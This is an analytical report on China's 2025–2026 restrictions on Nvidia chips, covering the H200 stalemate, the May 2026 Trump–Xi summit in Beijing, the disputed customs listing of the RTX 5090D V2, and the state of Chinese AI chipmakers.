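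On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (step 6). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel planned purchases. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The restriction applied to all foreign chipmakers, including AMD and Intel.

The ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres could have a wide effect, because most Chinese data centres have had some state help with construction. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data-centre projects since 2021. Reuters also reported, in an article republished by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), that a private company planning to use Nvidia chips had to suspend a project in a north-western province before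 breaking ground.

Reuters had only two sources, though, and they did not identify the agency responsible or know whether the guidance applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert lists the rule as in force but cites the November reporting and adds no independent confirmation. Because later projects are decided case by case, officials can also approve as many exceptions as they like without abandoning the policy.

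### The H200

Until January 2026, Chinese officials had reportedly singled out only two Nvidia chips by name, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both China-specific. That month Washington formally cleared sales to China of the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20. The same week, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. On 13 January the government also called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

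Officials were now both discouraging orders and checking shipments at the border, so a company that ignored the guidance could still have its chips stopped. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or at least $54 billion in total, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Suppliers of parts for the H200 halted production that month.

Even so, it was unclear whether China had adopted a ban on the H200. *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters article republished by The Standard, reports that the authorities gave no reasons for the measure and did not say whether it was formal or temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders. Customs, the industry ministry and the planning commission had not replied to questions by publication.

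The words "unless necessary" allowed for exceptions. The Information reported on 13 January that the government would approve purchases in special circumstances, such as research with universities, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed that officials were discussing exemptions of this kind. The customs order is compatible with these reports, although Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* calls it a fairly sharp twist after them. Blocking the chips at the border except for approved buyers lets the government decide who gets them and how many, and adjust the supply without announcing a new policy.

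Beijing seemed to be loosening its position by the end of January. A news report from that time, reproduced by LexisNexis, still called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier to shipments. But it described the uncertainty over Chinese approval as a matter of "recent weeks", which suggests that some approval had come or was close.

If so, it had produced no sales by 25 February, when Nvidia still did not know whether China would let any H200s in. The next-quarter forecast in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. The lack of sales doesn't prove that the customs block was still in place, because Washington had approved only small quantities and its conditions took time to meet.

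Little had changed by May, when The Next Web was still describing an H200 "procurement vacuum" in China.

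## What was said and agreed about chips at the Beijing summit?

Trump's visit to Beijing was his first meeting with Xi Jinping since approving H200 sales to China the previous December. The two had last met in October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, where they agreed a one-year trade truce (Huld, 2026, *The Xi-Trump Summit*). They seem to have barely discussed the H200 in Beijing, even though Washington had issued licences and no chips had arrived.

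### How Huang joined the trip

On Monday 11 May the White House published a list of executives who would travel with Trump. It included 17 chief executives, including Tim Cook of Apple and Elon Musk of Tesla, but not Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Feng and Ji, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang joins Trump’s trip to China at last minute*). Reuters reported the same day that he would not go. The Next Web reported that the trip would focus on agriculture, manufacturing and aviation (*Jensen Huang skips Trump’s China business delegation*).

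Semafor, an American news site, reported that the White House had invited executives from two chip companies, Qualcomm and Micron, even though Micron had failed a security review in China. Huang was a more awkward guest because Republicans were divided over selling Nvidia's chips to China. A House committee had recently advanced a bill that would give Congress 30 days to review and block sales of important chips to China. According to Semafor's sources, Huang and Trump had discussed how Nvidia's presence might attract unwelcome scrutiny. Even so, Huang had told CNBC the week before that it would be a privilege to go.

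Nvidia's Jensen Huang was on Air Force One by Tuesday night. A source told Reuters that Trump had called Huang that day after seeing reports that Huang wasn't invited, according to RTHK's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang joins Trump on China visit* (2026). Semafor's source said the call came in the morning and that Huang then flew to Alaska, where Air Force One was stopping to refuel. The news was out by 11:44 pm in Washington, almost noon on Wednesday 13 May in Beijing, according to the time stamp on the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang joins Trump on Air Force One* (2026).

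Trump then called CNBC's reporting "FAKE NEWS" in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Trump confirms he brought Jensen Huang on his expedition*. But the reports had correctly said that Huang was not on the list, which the White House itself had published.

Caixin, a Chinese financial news outlet, gave a different account, citing unnamed Nvidia sources. They said the arrangement had been made two days before Huang boarded on 13 May, according to Fudan University's analysis *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That would be 11 May, the day the White House published its list without him.

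The two versions conflict less than they seem to. Huang had already discussed going with Trump and had said publicly that he would go if invited. Nvidia may well have made travel plans in case he was, then gone ahead with them when Trump called. Boarding in Alaska fits either version, since it is a convenient place for a passenger from California to join a flight from Washington to Beijing. A White House spokesman said only that Huang's schedule had changed, which explains little, since Huang had been hoping for an invitation.

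The anonymous sources may have had motives too. Nvidia had reason to deny that its chief executive was an afterthought, while the reported call made Trump look decisive. Still, the story of the call is the better-supported account of when Trump decided. Reuters and Semafor both reported it, though perhaps from the same person, and it explains why the White House's list was out of date within two days. If officials had already settled Huang's place on Monday, they had no obvious reason to leave him off the list. Caixin's report is better evidence that Nvidia had prepared for the trip than that Trump had approved it.

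Huang joined too late to change the agenda much. American and Chinese trade officials were already negotiating in South Korea on 12 and 13 May, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry elaborates on outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade consultations* (2026). Their talks produced most of what the two governments later announced.

### The talks of 14 May

The official Xinhua readout of Xi's meeting with Trump at the Great Hall of the People on Thursday morning does not mention chips. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office, reprints the readout. According to it, Xi told Trump that the trade teams had reached balanced and positive results, and that China would open its economy further and welcomed more business with the United States. He also warned at some length about Taiwan. Trump introduced the visiting executives to him one by one.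 The readout also lists the Middle East, Ukraine and the Korean peninsula among the subjects discussed.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that 15 to 17 chief executives spoke about their companies' issues at the meeting, the Taipei Times reported. He did not say whether Huang was one of them. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* predicted that Huang would ask Beijing to let the H200 in and to relax its export curbs on rare-earth magnets and gallium, a metal used in chips. On 18 May, however, Huang told Bloomberg Television that he had not discussed H200 sales directly with Chinese officials, according to the Miami Herald's *China will open its market to AI chips from US*.

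### When did Washington clear the ten buyers?

That Thursday Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Its article, republished by The Standard, relies on three unnamed people. Two of them said that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, directly from Nvidia or through a distributor. The department had also approved a few distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn. Lenovo confirmed its approval on the record, while Nvidia, Foxconn and the four named buyers did not respond.

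Ten buyers at 75,000 chips each comes to 750,000 chips, worth about $20 billion at the price reported in January. That is a little over a third of what Chinese companies had ordered by then. Nvidia had not delivered any.

Accounts differ on when the department gave these approvals. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* puts them shortly before Thursday's meeting. Neowin's *US approves 10 Chinese firms to buy NVIDIA H200 chip* puts them after Trump's visit, although its text describes him as still in China. Reuters gave no date. The time stamp on Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) shows that the Reuters story was out by 2:16 pm in Pakistan. It was then late afternoon in Beijing, and the morning's talks were over. Readers could easily have assumed that a decision reported during the summit was made there.

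Earlier statements indicate that the US licensed the sales before the summit. Nvidia disclosed in February that it had a licence for small quantities. On 17 March Huang told reporters in California that the company had been "licensed for many customers in China" and was restarting H200 production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). On 22 April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that his department had licensed the exports but that the Chinese government had not allowed the sale. His testimony appears in a Democratic senator's letter, published in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026).

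So Washington had cleared at least some of the buyers, and probably most of them, weeks before the leaders met. It may have added a few in May. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (21 May 2026) says more than ten companies were "recently" cleared. But the Reuters story's main news was who the buyers were and how much they could buy. The licences did not result from the summit, and for the most part they were not a goodwill gesture to Xi ahead of it.

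It is less clear what happened to the orders in the meantime. Coons's letter says Huang claimed in March to have approval from both governments, which would contradict Lutnick. But the words Axios quoted cover only American licences and Chinese purchase orders. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Chinese customers had placed orders and later told Nvidia they could not go through with them. One of Reuters' sources said the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The source added that changes on the American side had partly caused the shift, but could not say exactly which changes.

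Huang may therefore have had good reason to be optimistic in March, and Lutnick may also have been right in April. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed after the summit that the company had licences but had earned no H200 revenue from them, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* reported.

### Greer's and Trump's accounts

Greer was the first American official to say publicly how much the Beijing talks had dealt with chips. He told Bloomberg Television that export controls on chips were "not a major topic" of the bilateral meeting, then went further and said the two sides had not discussed them there. According to Hunnicutt, a Reuters reporter, Greer said that whether to let the H200 in was a "sovereign decision" for China. He added that the Chinese were making their own decisions and were very committed to domestic production.

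Some accounts date this interview to 14 May and others to 15 May. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) is time-stamped 12:13 am UTC on 15 May, which was Thursday evening in Washington and 8:13 on Friday morning in Beijing. Greer could therefore describe Thursday's talks, but not Trump and Xi's meeting later on Friday morning at Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders live and work.

That was a smaller meeting, with a walk in the gardens. According to Xinhua's readout, the leaders reached important understandings on keeping economic relations stable and handling each other's concerns. The readout doesn't mention any specific products. Trump flew home the same day and talked to reporters at length on the plane.

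One of them asked whether advanced chips such as the H200 had come up, and Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) records Trump's answer. He first said "It didn't come up", then praised Huang and the H200, said that China needed the chip, and concluded "so yeah, it came up". He said China had not bought it because "they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own. He finished by saying that "something could happen on that".

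Taken literally, Trump's answer contradicts itself. Its second half also seems to contradict Greer, but Greer had denied a discussion of American export controls, while Trump was talking about whether China would buy a chip that those controls already allowed. They may also have had different meetings in mind. Huang supported the second half of Trump's answer on 18 May, saying that the president "had some conversations with the leaders" about the chip, though Huang may have been repeating what Trump had told him.

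Trump's statements about which subjects came up also don't seem to cover everything the two governments discussed. On the same flight, he said that he and Xi had not discussed tariffs, but a day later China's commerce ministry announced a "positive consensus" on tariff arrangements. Both statements can be true, because the trade teams had negotiated the tariffs separately.

Most likely, somebody raised the H200, probably Trump, and nobody negotiated over it. The remark that something could happen came with no promise, date or quantity, and no Chinese official publicly backed it up. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less keen on sales. After the summit, he acknowledged to NBC News that Trump had allowed some chips to go to China, but said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy and overtake it.

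Trump, Greer and Lutnick all said it was China's choice that no chips had been delivered. The Fudan researchers object that this account leaves out Washington's conditions, such as the 25% payment and the testing in the United States, which had raised Chinese fears of tampering. They have a point, and Reuters' source also thought that American changes had played a part. But Lutnick's explanation can hold even if those conditions did some harm, because Chinese companies had placed orders under the January rules and those orders stopped after their own government intervened.

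Beijing did not publicly explain its position. China's industry ministry and state planning agency did not respond to Reuters' questions about the H200. Huld compared the two governments' announcements and found that neither government had mentioned approving H200 imports as of 21 May.

### What the governments announced

China's commerce ministry published its list of results on Saturday 16 May in *Spokesperson's Remarks on the Preliminary Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*. The ministry called the results preliminary and said officials were still working out the details. On Sunday, the White House published a fact sheet that described them as "historic deals". Both documents cover trade and investment boards, farm goods and aircraft, but each includes items the other left out.

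| Subject | White House, 17 May | Chinese commerce ministry, 16 May |
|---|---|---|
| New boards | A Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment | The same two boards, with tariff cuts on the trade board's agenda |
| Tariffs | Nothing | Equal cuts by both sides, agreed in principle |
| Farm goods | Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year through 2028, on top of earlier soybean commitments | More trade in both directions, without a figure |
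| Aircraft | An initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft | A purchase without a number, and an American guarantee to supply engines and parts |
| Rare earths | China will address American concerns about shortages and about limits on processing equipment | Nothing |
| AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chips | Nothing | Nothing |

The $17 billion is a yearly rate, so the first payment covers only the rest of 2026. Trump told reporters that China might eventually buy up to 750 Boeing aircraft if the first 200 turned out well, but the fact sheet does not include the larger number. Neither government announced an extension of the trade truce, which was due to expire in November.

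The two sides were further apart on rare earths than the White House's wording suggests. These metals are used in magnets, motors and electronics. According to the White House fact sheet, China would address shortages of the rare earths yttrium, scandium and neodymium, and of indium, another scarce metal. When reporters asked China's commerce ministry about this on 20 May, it said it was continuing to review export applications that met its rules and was willing to work with the United States. Huld still considered the supply of rare earths unsettled.

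The new Board of Trade may not offer a way to settle the chip dispute. The White House limits it to "non-sensitive" goods, and both governments treat advanced chips as a security matter. The Chinese statement does not include that limit, so Beijing might try to raise chips there.

China agreed to buy American aircraft and said the United States had guaranteed to keep supplying engines and parts for them. Nvidia's Chinese customers had no such guarantee for chips, even after losing their H20 supply in 2025. There is no sign that anybody offered one, and it is impossible to say whether it would have persuaded Beijing to allow imports of the H200.

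The two governments made some progress on AI, although neither document records it. Trump said on the plane that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones. One suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and he answered "could be". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the first day that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

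China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The two countries had held one such meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, but never arranged a second. By late May 2026 neither had published a full agenda for the new talks, and no statement about them promised any change in the chip trade.

American beef producers gained more from the week than chipmakers did. On Friday 15 May, the US Meat Export Federation confirmed that Chinese customs had renewed the registrations of 425 American beef facilities for five years and added 77 new ones. Customs reportedly put the RTX 5090D V2 on its list of banned goods the same day.

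## How strong is the evidence that China banned the card?

Chinese customs published no notice when it reportedly banned the RTX 5090D V2. The claim comes from two reports, one in the Financial Times and one on HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site. Other outlets repeated one or the other. In June the board maker Colorful denied that there was a ban.

### The customs document

The Financial Times relied on a copy of a document and two people who knew about the matter. Zakomoldina's *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit* says the newspaper found that the card was added on Friday 15 May to a list of prohibited goods at customs checkpoints. The H20 and H200 were already on the list. Neither Chinese customs nor Nvidia answered the newspaper's questions.

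The list is better evidence than reporters had for most of China's earlier steps against Nvidia, which they knew of only from unnamed sources. It names a particular model, whereas a source can misremember an instruction or overstate how strict it was. The H200 entry also fits Reuters' January report that customs had told its agents not to let that chip in.

Still, a copy of a list shows only that somebody in the customs service had entered the card, not who ordered the entry or why. A list used at one port might also look much like a national one. The Financial Times had to correct its initial reporting on the scope of the September 2025 order against the RTX Pro 6000D, and a similar error is possible here.

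Some outlets that repeated the story went a little further than the evidence. The Next Web wrote that China stopped granting import permits for the card on 15 May, and Asia Times wrote that customs began blocking it that day. Customs officers may well have blocked the card, but a date on a list does not show that they turned back any shipments.

### What the board makers heard

HKEPC had its story from the trade. moocow, in *China banned RTX 5090 D2*, gives an edited English translation on a hardware forum. In it, Chinese board makers say that customs recently notified them that it would not approve the card, which therefore could not enter the country. Customs had also told logistics companies that it would issue no import permits. One person in the industry did not know the reason, and HKEPC wrote that the ban had caught Nvidia off guard. (English versions call the sources "motherboard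 manufacturers", which is probably a clumsy translation of a term that covers makers of graphics cards as well.)

The board makers and shippers are useful sources because customs would need to tell them about a ban. But they are anonymous, and none of them describes a specific shipment that customs officers refused. The claim that Nvidia was surprised has weaker support, because HKEPC does not attribute it to anyone at Nvidia.

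HKEPC was more cautious about the ban than some of the English-language outlets that quoted it. It opened by calling the ban a rumour and closed by saying it was still checking the information with several sources. Mujtaba's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* quotes most of the article but leaves out the closing line. Peddie writes that board makers "confirmed" to HKEPC that they had received customs notices, and that the ban applies only to this one model.

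HKEPC probably published before the Financial Times. It wrote after the US–China talks had ended, so no earlier than 15 May, and Trivium China dates the Financial Times report to 19 May. HKEPC called the matter a rumour and didn't mention the customs document cited by the Financial Times, so it probably hadn't seen that report. The order isn't certain, though, because HKEPC may have published at about the same time without having seen the other story.

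More importantly, neither report seems to rely on the other. The newspaper cites a document and two people, while the other report cites companies in the trade. But those two people could work for such companies, and both stories could be based on a single customs notice passed around the industry. The two reports are therefore much stronger evidence than one report that everybody copied, though they are not quite independent confirmations.

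### Was it "during the visit"?

The card went on the customs list on 15 May, the day Trump met Xi in the morning and then flew home. The accounts of the list give a date but no hour, so an official could have added the card during that meeting, while the American delegation was on its way to the airport, or after the plane had left.

"On the last day of the visit" is therefore accurate. Several headlines said "while Jensen Huang was in Beijing", a slightly stronger claim that nobody has shown to be true. The date is also only that of the entry on the list. The decision to ban the card came earlier, perhaps that morning and perhaps weeks before.

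Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) gives a third date for the measure taking effect, 20 May. The entry's description shows that this is the date of the news report. Treating it as the start of the ban would place the measure five days after Trump left.

### A published ban and an internal list

China has a formal procedure for banning imports. A revised Foreign Trade Law took effect on 1 March 2026, before customs reportedly listed the card. Under the law, the commerce ministry draws up and publishes catalogues, with other departments, of goods that are banned from import or restricted by licence or quota. The ministry can also temporarily restrict a product outside the catalogues if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. The law lists the permitted grounds, which include national security. Customs applies these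 decisions at the border.

The catalogues mostly list kinds of goods, such as waste or used machinery, by customs code. A single model of graphics card would be an odd entry because it shares its code with other graphics cards that China still lets in. Asia Times reported that Chinese buyers could still get the RTX 5080, the next card down in Nvidia's range.

The Financial Times instead described a list for use at checkpoints. Such a list can stop a shipment just as effectively, but an importer cannot look it up beforehand or easily contest a refusal. Officials can add or remove entries without telling the public, and ports may apply the list differently. The list may also just reflect another agency's decision. In October 2025, customs was already working with the Cyberspace Administration on checks of Nvidia chips.

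World Trade Organization rules require members to publish trade measures promptly and forbid most import bans, with an exception for security. A published ban on one American company's product would give the US government a document to cite in a complaint.

The Next Web reported around 21 May that customs had published no formal notice and that the legal basis was unknown. It suggested that the basis could be a national-security review, competition law or simply enforcement of the policy of buying Chinese chips. The Shenzhen trade office (深圳市商务发展促进中心) does not mention a ban on the card in the contents of its bulletins of trade measures for 18 May or 1 June.

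None of this is strong evidence against the reports. A local bulletin can list only what the government makes public, and the January customs order against the H200 was also unpublished. But the missing notice is a reason to doubt that the May measure was a formal ban under the Foreign Trade Law, and nobody has produced evidence that it was one.

Global Trade Alert classes the legal instrument as "unclear". The labels "in force" and "certainly harmful" in its entry don't confirm the ban. "In force" means that the database has no end date for the measure, and "certainly harmful" grades how such a measure affects foreign sellers.

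### Colorful's denial

Colorful, a Shenzhen board maker, contradicted the reports at Computex, the annual computer trade show in Taipei. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the company said "no such decision has been made" and that it was still making and selling the card. The article appeared on 5 June, three weeks after the reported listing.

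Colorful is well placed to know whether China banned the card. It is a Chinese company that makes the V2, which Nvidia sells only in China, so an import ban would affect it quickly. It is also the only board maker to have answered the reports under its own name. Mujtaba, who had also written Wccftech's earlier article on the ban, had some reason to press Colorful about it and no reason to welcome the company's answer.

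But the denial is weak evidence. Mujtaba paraphrases the company without naming the speaker or giving their job, and staff at a trade-show stand may know little about customs. Wccftech does not seem fully persuaded. Its headline attributes the claim to Colorful, and the article's web address and picture text describe the card as bypassing a ban, which would mean there was one.

Colorful was showing a new version of the V2, the iGame Arcanix, with its own circuit board, two power connectors and a fourth fan on the back. The card was built for overclocking, which means running a chip faster than its rated speed. Cards take months to develop, so Colorful must have begun well before 15 May. The new version is therefore weak evidence against a ban, even though a company would be unlikely to start designing such a product for a market it had just lost. By early June, showing the card cost little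 and might help to sell whatever the company had already made.

### Shops, prices and Nvidia's accounts

Finding the V2 for sale in Chinese shops would prove little about whether customs is blocking it, because those shops also sell Nvidia products that have no legal way into the country. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* reports that a third-party seller on JD.com offered the full RTX 5090 with a blower cooler and several versions of the RTX PRO 6000 before the listings disappeared. Both products are too powerful for Nvidia to sell in China without an American licence.

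Prices are not much better evidence. A ban should raise the V2's price, but Mujtaba wrote in May that prices for the Nvidia and AMD cards available in China were constantly rising anyway. The Next Web put the full RTX 5090 at $5,300, more than two and a half times its American list price, on South Korea's grey market, where no Chinese customs order applies. The shortage of export-compliant cards that Downing reported in November is consistent with a ban on the V2, but also with strong demand and a lack of memory chips.

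Nvidia (2026) gave more direct evidence in its report for the quarter to 26 July, telling investors that it had been able to ship "uncontrolled products to China, such as gaming". The quarter ended ten weeks after the reported listing, and companies word such statements carefully because investors can sue over false ones. Taken alone, the statement seems to support Colorful.

However, "uncontrolled" refers to American export controls, and "gaming" covers many cards, so Nvidia's sentence could be true even if China had blocked the V2 and allowed the rest. The same filing explicitly says that the Chinese government restricted sales of the H20 and the H200. That passage doesn't mention the V2, but it deals with American licences, which the V2 never needed.

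Nvidia's sales figures are too broad to show whether the ban had an effect. The Next Web had expected the August results to show one, but Nvidia's breakdown by market groups gaming cards with workstations and other products as "edge computing", which brought in $7.2 billion that quarter, 13% more than in the quarter before. If Nvidia had lost sales of 30,000 V2s, the loss would have been about $70 million even at full retail price, or 1% of that total. Nvidia did mention slower sales of consumer PCs, which it attributed to the cost of memory and complete systems.

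A sales figure for China would not settle the question either, because Nvidia assigns sales to countries by where the direct customer is headquartered and warns that the goods may end up elsewhere.

Chinese customs did not reply to the Financial Times, and the foreign ministry does not appear to have commented on the card. Such silence would be expected if the measure was unpublished. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the report is true. A false report might have drawn one, especially just after a summit that both governments called a success, but Chinese ministries often leave foreign press reports unanswered.

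### Can both sides be right?

Customs may have banned finished graphics cards but not bare processors, which have a different customs code. TSMC, Nvidia's main chip manufacturer, makes the V2's processor in Taiwan, and a board maker with a factory in mainland China could import it and build the card there. Both reports refer to the graphics card, and Colorful told Wccftech that it was still making the V2 as well as selling it.

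This would explain a good deal, but the ban would be a strange one. Companies that assembled the card abroad would lose their sales, while AI developers could still buy the same card from a Chinese factory. The explanation also fits badly with what the board makers told HKEPC. They were Chinese companies too, and they understood the notice to mean that the product could not enter China. And if Colorful knew of a partial ban, "no such decision" was at best misleading.

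Old stock is a more ordinary explanation. An import ban does not stop anyone from selling cards already in the country or using processors that have already arrived. When Nvidia cut off supplies of the first 5090D in the spring of 2025, board makers were still selling leftovers that summer. Colorful could easily have had enough parts to keep its production line going three weeks after the listing. Again, this explains the sales but not the denial, unless Colorful's staff saw that their warehouse was full and assumed the news was wrong.

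No source has reported a reversal, but officials may also have put the card on the list in May and taken it off before Computex. This explanation is attractive mainly because the Financial Times, HKEPC and Nvidia's July statement would all be correct, and so would Colorful, if it meant that there was no ban in June. Beijing had already seemed to soften towards the H200 within weeks of blocking it in January. Global Trade Alert gives no end date for the ban, but as with the RTX Pro 6000D order, that doesn't count against this explanation.

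Colorful also had reasons to deny a ban even if it knew of one. It had a new card to promote, and dealers do not like to order a product they may be unable to restock. A Chinese company may also prefer not to confirm, on the record to a foreign website, an order that its own government has kept quiet. The board makers who spoke to HKEPC avoided that risk by staying anonymous. But Colorful could have declined to comment, as Nvidia did, and a lie would have annoyed the same dealers once deliveries stopped.

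That leaves the possibility that the reports were wrong. They are unlikely to have been entirely invented, given the document, the newspaper's two sources and what board makers told HKEPC. A misunderstanding is easier to imagine. For example, customs might have marked the card for closer inspection and importers mistaken this for a ban, or officers at one port might have gone further than Beijing intended. In either case, Colorful could still say that there had been no decision.

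Several facts could separate these explanations, and companies in the trade must already know some of them.

| Missing fact | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's deliveries of V2 processors to mainland factories after 15 May | Regular deliveries would rule out old stock and suggest a ban on finished cards only, a reversal or a mistake |
| Production dates on V2s sold in China in late 2026 | If none is later than early summer, makers were probably using up old parts |
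| Customs papers for a refused shipment | They would prove enforcement and show whether officers stopped a card or a processor |
| A later copy of the customs list | If the V2 had gone from it, officials reversed the measure |
| Named statements from board makers that assemble the card outside mainland China | They could say whether finished cards still get through |

The listing is very probably real, because the document and the notices together are stronger evidence than the word of Colorful's unnamed spokesperson. The simplest explanation for the cards Colorful was still selling in June is old stock, perhaps with some assembly in China. The evidence for a lasting and complete ban is much weaker, consisting mostly of what importers expected to happen in May. Nobody has published proof that the card was still on the list by the end of the summer.

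## Why would China block this card?

Chinese customs gave no reason for the reported listing, so any account of the motive is a guess based on the circumstances. Beijing may have had more than one motive. It may have wanted to push AI developers towards Chinese chips, close an unofficial route to Blackwell computing power, or gain something to bargain with. It may have objected to products weakened for China, or to relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

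A good explanation should also account for why customs did not block the RTX 5080, another Blackwell card, which stayed on sale in China.

### Steering buyers towards Chinese chips

Most commentators started with the central government's wish for AI companies to buy domestic chips. Tom's Hardware linked the ban to this goal, and Trump gave much the same reason for the stalled H200 sales. According to The Next Web, Beijing had justified its instructions to the largest AI companies by saying that Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan chips now matched the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D for the relevant work.

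The policy behind those instructions is self-reliance. China wants to design, make and use its own chips, even while they are worse than foreign ones. Besides keeping foreign AI chips out of new state-funded data centres, it has offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, as *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports. The subsidies offset some of the cost of the extra electricity that Chinese chips need to do the same work. Because China is subsidising the use of weaker domestic chips, it has an obvious reason to block sales of better foreign ones.

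If the motive was to help Chinese AI chips, the RTX 5090D V2 should have been taking sales from them, but a board maker told HKEPC that it wasn't. According to the passage Mujtaba quotes, a ban would not help Chinese AI chips because Nvidia had already locked the card's AI performance. Peddie agrees and calls the ban "strategically incoherent".

But the lock limits the speed of each card, not the number a company can buy, and the cards are cheap. Eight V2s at the official list price cost about $20,000, which is roughly the price the research group Epoch AI assumes for one Ascend 950DT, Huawei's most powerful AI chip of 2026.

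| | Rough price | Four-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 2,000 trillion | 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| Eight RTX 5090D V2s | $19,800 | 9,500 trillion | 192 GB | 10,752 GB/s |
| One Nvidia B300 (data-centre Blackwell) | $40,000 | 13,500 trillion | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s |

The eight cards each have a separate 24 GB of memory, so they are a poor substitute for the Ascend when a model is large. They look like much better value for a small model copied onto every card, even if the buyer needs more servers and pays more for electricity. The comparison assumes a price for the Ascend, and Chinese shops often charged more than list price for the V2. Still, the gap is wide enough that the board maker's objection seems wrong for buyers running small models.

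A better objection is that Chinese chipmakers had little to sell to anyone the ban turned away.

### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor. The 950PR has 128 GB of fairly slow memory (1,600 GB/s) and suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the prompt. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for the second stage, when the model generates its answer token by token. According to Epoch AI, even the 950DT does eight-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

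Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and it plans one with 8,192. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared connections that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much faster chips. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar figure of about 4%, even though it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips. It uses the figure to argue for keeping export controls.

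Press reports of Huawei's plans may count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, rather than chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. The Ascend 910C and 950 each contain two dies, so this would make about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends will use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Another 750,000 will use a slower type, and the rest need foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

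Huawei's Ascend processors are also slow to make. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a silicon wafer into finished processors, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. If Huawei's manufacturer had started extra wafers on the day customs listed the V2, the chips would have been finished in January 2027.

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is smaller but growing fast. Its revenue reached 3.5 billion yuan (about $530 million) in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). The company aims for at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue from 2026 to 2028, so it would need to average about 10 billion yuan a quarter from October 2026 on, nearly three times its record. It had 11.7 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, which suggests that it expects to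 sell a lot more. JP Morgan's analysts expected it to get 300,000 to 350,000 chips in 2026, according to 3DTested.

Alibaba designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. On 20 May 2026, five days after the reported listing, it unveiled the Zhenwu M890, which has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory and performs 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 60% of the H100's speed. These specifications come from Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*. Shipments of all Zhenwu chips so far total 560,000, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*; Peddie mistakenly attributes that total to the M890 alone. More than 400 customers have used Zhenwu chips, including China Telecom and the carmaker FAW. TrendForce, a market research firm, describes a server in which 128 M890s work as a single computer. Alibaba plans to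 triple the chip's performance again in 2027.

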